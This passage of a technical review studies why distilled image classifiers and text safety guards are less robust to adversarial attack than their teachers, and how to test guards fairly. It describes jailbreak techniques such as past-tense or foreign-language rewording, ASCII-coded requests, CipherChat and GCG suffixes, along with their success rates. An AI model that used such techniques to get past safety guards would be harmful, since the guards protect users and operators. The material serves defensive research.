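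Networks do eventually fit these pictures if training continues, and robust overfitting sets in as they do. To test what a network learns from the pictures, Lee and Chung randomly shuffled the pictures' labels and ran ordinary adversarial training. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these training pictures, which it could only do by memorising them. Its robust accuracy on the test set rose and fell almost exactly as it had with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable pictures, test performance dropped sharply. The correct labels of the unlearnable pictures had therefore taught the network almost nothing it could use on new pictures.

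Between its peak and the end of training, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training overfitted and lost the ability to classify about 10% of the test pictures correctly under attack. It gained that ability for only about 3%. The final network still classified over 95% of the first group correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them fell to nearly zero as the attack approached the usual limit, a small change of 8 brightness levels.

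### How confident labels lead to memorising

Lee and Chung analysed an artificial two-class task to explain why the choice of teacher matters. Each picture has several patches, one containing a signal that reveals the class and the others containing random noise. In most pictures the signal is a feature u, which the student can learn, but in a few it is a feature v, which the student's weights can't respond to.

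Both teachers are robust and give confident, correct answers on the u pictures. On the v pictures, one teacher recognises v and gives a confident answer. The other doesn't recognise v, so it gives each class a probability of 50%.

Training changes the student's logit for the correct class according to the gradient q − p, where p is the teacher's probability for that class and q is the student's on the attacked picture. The student starts near q = 0.5, and training goes as follows:

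1. On the u pictures, both teachers have p close to 1, so the gradient is about −0.5 and raises the student's logit. The feature u appears in nearly every picture, so the student learns it quickly. As q approaches 1, the gradient fades to zero.
2. On the v pictures, the student can't use the signal, and q stays near 0.5. With the uncertain teacher, p is also 0.5, the gradient is about zero, and the student has no reason to change.
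3. With the confident teacher, p is close to 1 and the gradient stays at about −0.5. The noise is the only other thing in the picture that the weights can respond to, so the student gradually memorises it. This takes longer than learning u, because each noise pattern appears in only one picture.
4. An attacker can now add a little of a memorised noise pattern to a new u picture. The student responds to the pattern strongly enough to overturn what it learned from u.

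The order of these steps matches robust overfitting in real networks, where robust accuracy first rises and then falls. Lee and Chung proved that, under their assumptions, the robust error on new u pictures approaches zero with the uncertain teacher and is at least about one half with the confident one. A hard label has the same effect as the confident teacher, since it also sets p to 1. The confident teacher may well be the more robust classifier of the two, but it relies on something the student can't detect.

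They then simulated the task with 200 training examples and got the predicted pattern. To test it on real pictures, they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 pictures with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable pictures grew, both under adversarial training without a teacher and with the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 as teacher. With the Chen WideResNet-34-10 as teacher, it held steady, and the student never reached 100% robust accuracy on its training data because it did not learn the unlearnable pictures.

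The proof covers a much simpler situation than real distillation. The network has two layers, and Lee and Chung designed it so that it cannot detect v. The attacks used in training alter only the patch containing the signal, while the attacks at test time can alter any patch. Attacks in real training can change every pixel, which may make memorised details harder to exploit than in the proof's setting.

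The proof also requires the number of input dimensions to be roughly the square of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. The simulation also violated this condition, with only 100 dimensions per patch, and still behaved as predicted, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

The Sehwag teacher in the first table is a harder problem for the theory. It had the same architecture as its students, so it can't have used features they were unable to represent, yet they did poorly. Lee and Chung's self-distillation experiments raise the same problem. A ResNet-18 overfitted less when taught by a copy of itself saved at its robust peak, and more when taught by the final, overfitted copy. Confident labels therefore seem to do harm even when teacher and student have the same capacity. The student's robustness may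 depend on which features it actually finds in its training data, and its architecture is only one influence on that.

### Confident and uncertain teachers compared

If confident labels are the main problem, changing the teacher should matter whichever distillation method is used. Lee and Chung tested this with two teachers and the five methods described in the previous section. The confident teacher, a Gowal WideResNet-70-16, had an average entropy of 0.059 on attacked unlearnable pictures, about the same as a 99%/1% split between two classes. The uncertain teacher, a Chen WideResNet-34-20, had an average entropy of 1.882, about the same as an even split across six or seven classes. The attack in the table is AutoAttack.

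| Method | Confident teacher: clean | Confident teacher: attacked | Uncertain teacher: clean | Uncertain teacher: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.26% | 40.07% | 85.26% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 84.41% | 40.49% | 84.83% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 84.37% | 38.40% | 84.44% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 84.10% | 40.51% | 85.69% | 52.08% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 84.50% | 43.91% | 85.26% | 52.73% |
| Average | 84.33% | 40.68% | 85.10% | 50.59% |

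The uncertain teacher's students were on average ten points more robust than the confident teacher's students, although the uncertain teacher was eight points less robust than the confident one (57.71% against 66.10%). The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method, since the worst method with the uncertain teacher beat the best method with the confident one by almost five points. Clean accuracy differed by less than one point.

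Much of the difference appeared late in training. Under the 20-step PGD attack, the confident teacher's students lost an average of 7.2 points between their peak and the end of training, while the uncertain teacher's students lost 0.5. If Lee and Chung had stopped every student at its peak, the gap under that attack would have shrunk from 12.5 points to 5.8. Early stopping is therefore an easy but partial remedy, because the confident teacher's students were less robust even at their peak.

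These two teachers differ in size and training as well as confidence, so Lee and Chung repeated the comparison across 19 RobustBench teachers. The teacher's entropy on unlearnable pictures had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not help predict it.

They also varied the attack's strength in both training and testing. A weaker attack leaves fewer pictures unlearnable, so the teacher's confidence should matter less. This table compares students of two teachers, the Chen WideResNet-34-10 (entropy 1.91) and the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 (entropy 0.20).

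| Largest change per pixel, in brightness levels | Unlearnable pictures | Chen's student: attacked | Gowal's student: attacked | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.6 |
| 6 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.0 |
| 8 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.6 |
| 10 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.8 |

Under a weak attack, the difference almost disappears along with the unlearnable set, as the theory predicts. The difference would shrink somewhat anyway, because a weak attack leaves any two students closer to their clean accuracy.

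Finding a suitable teacher takes less work than building the full unlearnable set. An engineer can train one network with ordinary adversarial training, collect the training pictures it gets wrong under attack when its robustness peaks, and measure each candidate teacher's average entropy on attacked copies of those pictures. A teacher that has learned very little would also have high entropy, so the measure is useful only for choosing among good teachers. All the teachers that Lee and Chung compared were already more robust than the student could become without a teacher.

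The labels also have to be uncertain about the right pictures and classes. Zi and colleagues tried label smoothing, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the true class to the others on every picture. Their student's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 47.88% and fell to 43.92% by the end of training. With a robust teacher's soft labels, it peaked at 51.49% and ended at 51.32%.

### Attack types missing from text training data

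With text, the training data may also lack whole kinds of attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot may resist an elaborate, optimised attack and still answer the same request when it is written in the past tense or in another language. The paper distinguishes two sources of error in adversarial training. Training may fail to find the most damaging change to a given prompt, or the training set may not contain prompts like the ones attackers will write.

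Distributional Adversarial Training used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text before or after the text it is given, to widen the training set. The model received the start of a harmful answer and wrote prompts that might have led to it. It generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful request, and the 16 that worked best against the chatbot being protected went into the training set, 1,600 in all. The chatbot was then trained to refuse these prompts while an attack shifted the numbers that represent each token, which avoids the search for real replacement words.

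The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as answered if any of five attacks succeeded, including two not shown.

| Training | Gradient-guided word search | Many random variations of the prompt | Prompts from the diffusion model | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Shifted token numbers only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
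| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Each half of the method fixed a weakness that the other did not. Using more varied prompts also helped. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. Adding prompts helped much less if they had failed against the original chatbot. Sixteen of these gave less protection than one that had worked.

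The largest improvement was against the same kind of prompts that the chatbot had trained on, so these figures might understate how well a new kind of attack would work. Training also made the chatbot answer fewer harmless requests that look suspicious. Its score on a test of such requests fell from 0.66 to 0.46, the same as with shifted token numbers alone.

Hu and colleagues tested ordinary chatbots of 8 and 14 billion parameters, with no teacher involved. Their results support the idea that language models have weak robustness partly because their training leaves out some types of attack, but whether this explains the gap between a student and its teacher remains untested. It plausibly would if the teacher was trained on many kinds of attack and the distillation data contained only a few.

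### Copied errors and missing skills

Two other causes are still conjectures for text. One is that the student learns its teacher's mistakes. If a teacher guard fails to recognise requests in ASCII codes, it labels them harmless, and training on those labels makes the student more likely to let similar requests through. A small student may overgeneralise and label any message made of numbers harmless. The guard of Lee and colleagues and its teacher both failed on the CipherChat attack, which is consistent with copying, but two models can also fail independently on the same unfamiliar input. A proper test would train one student on the teacher's labels and another on labels corrected by people, then attack both.

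The other conjecture is that the student lacks a skill needed to reach the right verdict. In ASCII codes, "forge" is 102 111 114 103 101. A large guard that can decode this may correctly label a coded request as harmful, with high confidence. A small student that can't decode it can match the label only by memorising particular sequences or by flagging numbers in general. This would be like an image whose signal the student can't detect. Hard labels would make the problem worse if the image theory carries over to text, because they mark every answer as certain.

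CipherChat doesn't settle this either. Lee and colleagues' student learned to catch this attack from 25 examples. It may have learned to read the code, or only to recognise that a request is encoded. A tester could find out by encoding harmless requests in the same way, since the student would block these too if it only recognised the code.

An operator who doesn't know which cause is limiting the student's robustness can add data, change the teacher or enlarge the student, and see which change helps. The table lists the results to expect for each cause. Experiments have tested only some of these predictions, mainly those about changing an image classifier's teacher.

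| Cause | Evidence | Add data | Change the teacher | Enlarge the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher is too large for the student to copy | Images; later results conflict with it | Little effect | A smaller teacher helps | Helps |
| The student's attacks don't transfer to the teacher | Images; strong correlation, and weighting helps | Helps if attacks on the new examples transfer | A teacher that responds to the student's attacks helps | Helps only if its attacks then transfer better |
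| The teacher is confident on examples the student can't learn | Images; tested in several ways | Learnable examples help, unlearnable ones do harm | A robust but less certain teacher helps | Helps, because fewer examples are unlearnable |
| The training data lacks some attack types | Text; tested on chatbots, not on students | New attack types help, more of the same doesn't | Little effect if the prompts stay the same | Little effect |
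| The student copies the teacher's errors | Conjecture | More labels from the same teacher don't help, human corrections do | Helps if the new teacher doesn't make the same errors | Doesn't help, and may make the student copy errors more closely |
| The student lacks a necessary skill | Conjecture | Helps only if the examples teach the skill | Little effect, though less certain labels may reduce memorising | Helps if the larger model has the skill |

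## Does a larger student close the gap?

A larger image classifier can usually learn to withstand attacks that defeat a smaller one when both are trained as students. With language models, size alone doesn't reliably bring robustness, but larger models learn more from each adversarial example they train on.

### Fewer unlearnable pictures

Lee and Chung used four architectures to look for unlearnable pictures, the ones that do harm when a confident teacher leads the student to memorise them. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks with the same six methods, four of which use a teacher. The table sorts the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by how many of the 60 networks classified them correctly under attack.

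| Architecture | Parameters | No network correct (unlearnable) | Some networks correct | All networks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 8,979 (18.0%) | 21,636 (43.3%) | 19,385 (38.8%) |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 5,217 (10.4%) | 22,884 (45.8%) | 21,899 (43.8%) |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 1,697 (3.4%) | 28,693 (57.4%) | 19,610 (39.2%) |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 1,559 (3.1%) | 32,044 (64.1%) | 16,397 (32.8%) |

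The unlearnable share drops from 18% to about 3% and then nearly levels off. But the last step, from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-34-10, adds only 28% more parameters. If the unlearnable count had kept falling at the rate between ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, it would have reached about 1,350, so the decline does slow, but less than it first appears. The architectures also differ in design, so size may not explain the whole drop.

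Most of the pictures that became learnable moved to the middle column. A large network can learn them, but only with some training methods or some random starts. The fall in the last column may mean little, because one poor run out of 60 removes a picture from it.

How much size helps also depends on the teacher. When the student grew from MobileNetV2 to WideResNet-34-10, the number of pictures that every student of the Gowal teacher failed on fell by 81%, from 13,357 to 2,579. For the Chen teacher, it fell by 19%, from 11,926 to 9,682. The Chen teacher's predictions are uncertain for many of these pictures, so training does little to make its students fit them, however large they are. Yet its ResNet-18 students were far more robust on test pictures than the Gowal teacher's, so having few pictures that every student fails on doesn't guarantee a robust student.

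A much larger student can also be only slightly more robust. Using ARD and the same robust teacher, Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet18 student whose robust accuracy was only one point higher than that of their MobileNetV2 student, which has about a fifth of the parameters.

### Text classifiers of different sizes

The most systematic evidence on text comes from classifiers trained on ordinary labels rather than a teacher model's outputs. For *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. Their main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find ten tokens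 that change its classification when added to the end of a text.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, the largest Pythia model was right on 96% of ordinary inputs and the smallest on 88%, but larger models were no more robust.

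Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the same project, that the random seed or the choice of pretraining checkpoint could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

Adversarial training produced much clearer trends. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but needed more computation, because each round took more. If they started out more robust than smaller models, they kept that advantage but didn't increase it.

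A small amount of adversarial training could improve robustness more than a large increase in model size. On spam, Pythia models received adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as their pretraining. Attacks that had succeeded 50% of the time then succeeded less than 10% of the time with the same budget. For a guard model, this suggests that a larger student is most useful when hostile training prompts are scarce, such as when people have to write them. If a program can generate plenty of useful prompts, training a small student for more rounds may take less computation.

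Larger models were also more robust to a slightly different attack. After training on attacks that put adversarial tokens at the end of a text, they kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. The training did not reliably protect models of any size when the tokens came at the beginning.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models trained against a weak attack are better at resisting a stronger one. In the earlier account, training on random tokens protected only the larger models against GCG, but in the later paper it helped the smaller models more.

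### Attack and defence budgets

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. On a log-log plot of attacker against defender computation, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of a, multiplying the defender's computation by k multiplies the computation the attacker needs by kᵃ. If the slope were 0.6 (an invented figure), the attacker would need only about four times as much computation to match ten times as much adversarial training. For a model of any given size, the attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides double their computation.

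The balance moved towards the defender as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation, and it may not apply to a guard in use. GCG runs the target model at every step, so a larger target takes more compute to attack. But when an attacker sends prompts to a live chatbot, the operator supplies that compute. The operator also has to run the larger guard on every harmless prompt.

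### Chatbots of different sizes

The effect of size is hard to isolate by comparing finished chatbots, because they also differ in their training. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 hostile prompts to each of seven chatbots but didn't distil any models. A language model judged the answers, and the table includes answers it rated only partly harmful.

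| Chatbot | Parameters | Harmful or partly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 30.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 29.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 18.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 9 billion | 26.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 14 billion | 20.0% |

The chatbots' results did not consistently improve or worsen with parameter count. The largest did slightly worse than the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and the smallest did much better than Mistral. Rates ranged from 17% to 62% among the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so something other than size made a very large difference.

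This doesn't show that size has no effect. Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers (rank correlation −0.64), but with only seven models, the correlation would have to be about −0.79 or stronger to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Another weakness is that Phi-4 judged the answers, including its own, and Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet validated its ratings against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4, which itself rated only 2.6% of all the answers fully harmful.

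A large student can also lose safety during distillation, as all three larger students (12 to 14 billion parameters) did in Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment.

### What size does in ordinary distillation

Much of the evidence on student capacity comes from distillation without adversarial attacks. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier with two convolutional layers on teachers with four, six, eight and ten. As the teachers grew, they became more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell. The paper suggests that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to copy and that their soft labels were too certain.

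Their remedy was a teacher assistant, a medium-sized network that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. On CIFAR-10, the two-layer student scored 70.16% without a teacher, 72.57% with the ten-layer teacher, and 73.51% with a four-layer assistant in between. In four other comparisons, the assistant added 0.3 to 0.8 points. Each score was the best test result from 120 trials with different training settings, so differences this small are uncertain.

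Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied capacity in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that three quantities predict a student's loss on new text to within about 1%: its number of parameters N, the number of tokens D it learns from, and the teacher's own loss L_T. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on L_T. In outline, the law is

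student's loss = L_T + F · (A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ)ᵞ

A, B and the exponents are positive constants fitted to the experiments. F depends on the teacher's loss and on how it compares with the loss the student would have reached without a teacher.

Under the formula, a better teacher can produce a worse student, because L_T falls and F rises as the teacher improves, and eventually F rises by more than L_T falls. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends on their training data as well as their size. A larger student can make use of a better teacher.

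A larger student helps only up to a point if the amount of data stays the same. Suppose, with invented values, that A / Nᵅ is 0.30, B / Dᵝ is 0.20 and α is 0.5. Making the student four times larger halves the first term, so the sum in brackets falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Without more data, no increase in the student's size could bring the sum below 0.20.

Engineers often increase data in proportion to model size, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two improved the result. Busbridge and colleagues therefore varied them separately. Their scaling law covers only how well a student predicts ordinary web text, so anyone testing robustness also needs to vary size and data separately.

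### Why smooth functions need more parameters

A model may need to be much larger to be robust than to be accurate. In general, a model can fit n training examples with about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, under certain conditions, fitting them smoothly takes at least about n × d, where d is the number of dimensions in the input. "Smoothly" means that a small change to the input can't change the output much. The Lipschitz constant L measures this as the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

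L ≥ (ε / σ) · √(nd / p)

Here p is the number of parameters, σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's squared training error is below σ². For the same fit, quartering the number of parameters doubles the minimum steepness.

A simplified version of the proof uses random labels of +1 and −1:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. In many high-dimensional spaces, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value nearly everywhere, a property related to isoperimetry. The chance that it matches n random labels is therefore tiny, at most about exp(−nd / L²).
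2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions.
3. The chance that any of them matches the labels is at most about exp(p − nd / L²), which is negligible unless p is at least about nd / L². If L has to stay small and fixed, p must grow in proportion to n × d.

Distillation doesn't avoid this requirement. Bubeck and Sellke show that training a large network first and then distilling it improves the small network's bound by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

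Operators still can't use the bound to decide how large a guard should be, mainly because nobody knows the right value of d for text. Suppose a guard trains on 300,000 prompts of 512 tokens and represents each token with 768 numbers. Counting every number gives d = 393,216, so n × d is about 118 billion. If the prompts really vary in only 50 independent ways, n × d is 15 million. Bubeck and Sellke faced the same uncertainty with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. They assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gave a minimum of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. They compared this with earlier experiments, in which robust networks for the task had about 0.2 to 3 million parameters, but called the comparison "highly speculative".

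Having n × d parameters also wouldn't guarantee success. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) points out that the law predicts only that a smooth fit may exist at that size, and training might not find it. The bound applies only to models that fit their training labels more closely than the noise level, so stopping training early could avoid it. It also measures change by straight-line distance, whereas an attacker can rewrite a prompt completely. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes some of the conditions to cover models with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another, but its result is still a minimum.

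### Measuring the effects of size and data

None of these studies varied the size of a distilled text guard and then attacked it, so an operator who wants to know whether a larger student is worth its cost has to measure the effect directly. A simple way is to compare two slopes:

1. Train students of at least three sizes from the same model family, with the same teacher, training data and method.
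2. Keep the smallest size and train it with increasing numbers of hostile prompts, leaving the harmless prompts unchanged.
3. Set every student's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, so that none looks robust merely by blocking more.
4. Attack each student adaptively, using the same starting prompts and number of tries. Attack the teacher in the same way.
5. Calculate how much each doubling of size or data reduces the attack's odds of success, which are its successes divided by its failures.

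Odds are better than percentage points here because a fall from 4% to 2% is proportionally as large as one from 40% to 20%, but is only 2 percentage points instead of 20. Howe and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds in many of their plots. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Student's parameters | Hostile training prompts | Attack success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
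| 100 million | 10,000 | 40% | 0.667 |
| 200 million | 10,000 | 37% | 0.587 |
| 400 million | 10,000 | 34% | 0.515 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 32% | 0.471 |
| 100 million | 40,000 | 25% | 0.333 |

Adding hostile data is a better choice for this guard than enlarging the student. Doubling the student's size twice cut the odds from 0.667 to 0.515, or about 12% per doubling. Doubling the hostile data twice cut them from 0.667 to 0.333, or about 29% per doubling.

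Suppose the teacher has 8 billion parameters and the attack succeeds against it 22% of the time (odds of 0.282). If the slopes stayed constant, matching the teacher by increasing only the student's size would take about 6.7 doublings, making the student larger than the teacher, at 10 billion parameters. Increasing only the training data would take about 2.5 doublings, to 56,000 hostile prompts. These projections are rough because either slope may flatten. The data slope will probably flatten early if the new prompts only repeat kinds of attack already in the training set, so it helps to keep one kind of attack out of training and test on it separately.

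Chance could easily produce the small slope for size in this example. With 500 attacks on each student, the fall from 40% to 34% has a margin of error of about six points either way. With 2,000 attacks the margin is about three points, but this accounts only for the choice of prompts. Since the random seed had a large effect on the Pythia models, the operator should also train each student several times with different seeds. If results for one size differ by eight points between runs, a six-point improvement from a larger student is weak evidence that size helps.

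Training one more student, with 400 million parameters and 40,000 hostile prompts, would show whether size and data reinforce each other. If their effects multiplied, the odds of a successful attack would be 0.667 × 0.773 × 0.5 = 0.258, a success rate of about 20%. A measured rate of 14% would mean that the larger student had gained more from the extra prompts than the small one did. The operator would then have underestimated the benefit of size by testing it only with the smaller training set.

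## Which tests reveal the gap between student and teacher?

A test can measure the gap between student and teacher fairly only if its labels don't come from the teacher, both models have the same false-alarm rate, and each model is tested with attacks developed against it. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt then shows whether chance could explain the difference. If a test skips any of these steps, a weaker student can look equal to its teacher. Accuracy on ordinary inputs can't replace such a test, because image classifiers that almost match on that measure can differ by ten points under attack.

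### A claim of parity on hostile prompts

In August 2026, Cruz Filho and colleagues published a comparison of Llama Guard 3 and the students they had distilled from it to run on ordinary processors. The teacher labelled about 97,000 training prompts from 24 public datasets as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm. The researchers tested every model on another 6,361 prompts, which the teacher never labelled.

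| Part of the test set | Prompts | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,585 | AttaQ, SALAD-Bench, SimpleSafetyTests | Choosing between models |
| Reference | 1,176 | AILuminate, a public safety standard | The main comparison |
| Hostile | 3,000 | ALERT | Adversarial phrasing |
| Harmless | 600 | Prompts held back from the training datasets | False alarms |

The first three parts contain only harmful prompts. The score for them is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the seven kinds of harm.

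| Model | Parameters | Development | Reference | Hostile (95% interval) | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.545 | 0.556 | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 0.508 | 0.503 | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% |
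| MiniLM student | 22 million | 0.532 | 0.499 | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% |
| BiLSTM student | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.439 | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% |
| TextCNN student | 4 million | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% |
| Word-frequency student | – | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% |

Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the teacher leads on the reference prompts and that the better students match it on the hostile ones. They don't claim that DistilBERT beats the teacher, because the intervals overlap.

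The word-frequency student in the last row is a reason for doubt. It counts words and short strings of letters and can't follow a sentence, yet it was the best student on the reference prompts, less than three points behind a model with 8 billion parameters. A guard can apparently come close to the larger model's score on this test by recognising vocabulary, which an attacker would change first.

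The hostile prompts are also a fixed attack set that nobody developed against any of these guards. The study excluded jailbreak detection, which it treated as a job for separate models. Its result therefore covers harmful requests in hostile wording, but not requests disguised to get past a guard.

The study's lead affiliation is Quickium Technology, a company with an interest in small guards that work well. The paper does include unflattering results: even the best models let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts, and the half-billion-parameter student lost accuracy when compressed to run faster. The compressed version, whose published response time is 128 milliseconds, scored 0.467 on the reference prompts. That is 8.9 points behind the teacher, compared with 5.3 points for the uncompressed version.

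### Equal false-positive rates

DistilBERT scored three points above its teacher on the hostile prompts, but it flagged 62 of the 600 harmless prompts, while the teacher flagged 29. A test set with no harmless prompts doesn't penalise a guard for flagging too much. Macro-F1 does penalise naming the wrong kind of harm, so a guard that assigned all seven kinds to every prompt would score only 0.25 on a balanced set. But if an operator only wants to know whether to block a prompt, a guard that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the hostile prompts.

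Cruz Filho and colleagues also give the block-or-pass results for three models, with all the harmful prompts pooled.

| Model | Harmful prompts blocked, of 5,761 | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT student | 4,442 (77.1%) | 1,319 | 62 (10.3%) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4,241 (73.6%) | 1,520 | 29 (4.8%) |
| Qwen2.5 student | 4,078 (70.8%) | 1,683 | 23 (3.8%) |

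Of the three models, those that block more harmful prompts also flag more harmless ones. Three models that were equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones would show the same pattern if their thresholds differed. If 1% of an operator's traffic were harmful, DistilBERT would catch about 35 more harmful prompts than the teacher in every 100,000 prompts, and raise up to 5,400 more false alarms. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the harmless test prompts include a disproportionate number that look suspicious.

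A fair comparison would set each model's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless prompts, then count the harmful prompts each one misses. Cruz Filho and colleagues sensibly kept every threshold at 0.5, because their development prompts are all harmful and tuning on them would have lowered the thresholds without any penalty for false alarms. The closest to a fair comparison is between the teacher and the Qwen2.5 student, which raised six fewer false alarms but missed 163 more harmful prompts. Lowering the student's threshold until it flagged 29 harmless prompts, as the teacher did, would recover some of the 163, but the published figures don't show how many.

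Six hundred harmless prompts are too few to match the rates precisely, because the 95% interval for the teacher's rate of 4.8% still runs from 3.2% to 6.5%.

A score averaged over all thresholds doesn't solve the problem. The usual one, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a guard scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports both the AUC and the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate for three of Meta's jailbreak detectors, using English prompts from datasets outside the training data.

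| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.980 | 97.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The detector with the lowest AUC caught the most attacks at the false-positive rate an operator might use. AUC covers every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, so a detector that does well at 20% or 50% raises its AUC even though no operator would want to run it at those rates.

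Tests should also wrap the harmless prompts in the same jailbreak techniques as the attacks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 guards and general chatbots used as guards, and gave some of them harmless requests wrapped this way. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, so it was mostly reacting to the wrapping. Only two detectors caught most harmful requests drawn as ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters), and both also flagged most of the harmless ones.

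### Independent labels and unfamiliar prompts

Cruz Filho and colleagues took their test labels from the datasets themselves so that the teacher would not influence them. They had to convert each dataset's categories into their seven, and they dropped 441 of the original 6,802 test prompts that didn't fit. Nobody has checked the converted labels against human judgement. The researchers argue that a conversion error would affect all the models alike, but it could favour any model that makes the same error. A tester can estimate the effect of these errors by having people relabel a random sample without seeing either model's output.

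The test prompts should be as independent as the labels. The study's 600 harmless test prompts did not appear in training, but they came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The students had therefore seen thousands of similar harmless prompts, which may partly explain why the Qwen2.5 student raised fewer false alarms than its teacher.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this kind of familiarity can help. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, every AUC was above 0.99. When Fomin instead tested on one whole dataset at a time, held out of training, the AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.92, a loss of 8.0 to 16.5 points. For one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

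Datasets have recognisable styles, and another of Fomin's classifiers could tell which dataset a prompt came from at least 86% of the time. Several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising their source. The equivalent precaution for a student guard is to test it on datasets that weren't used to train it. Those datasets should also be absent from the teacher's training data, which is hard to confirm when the developer hasn't published that data.

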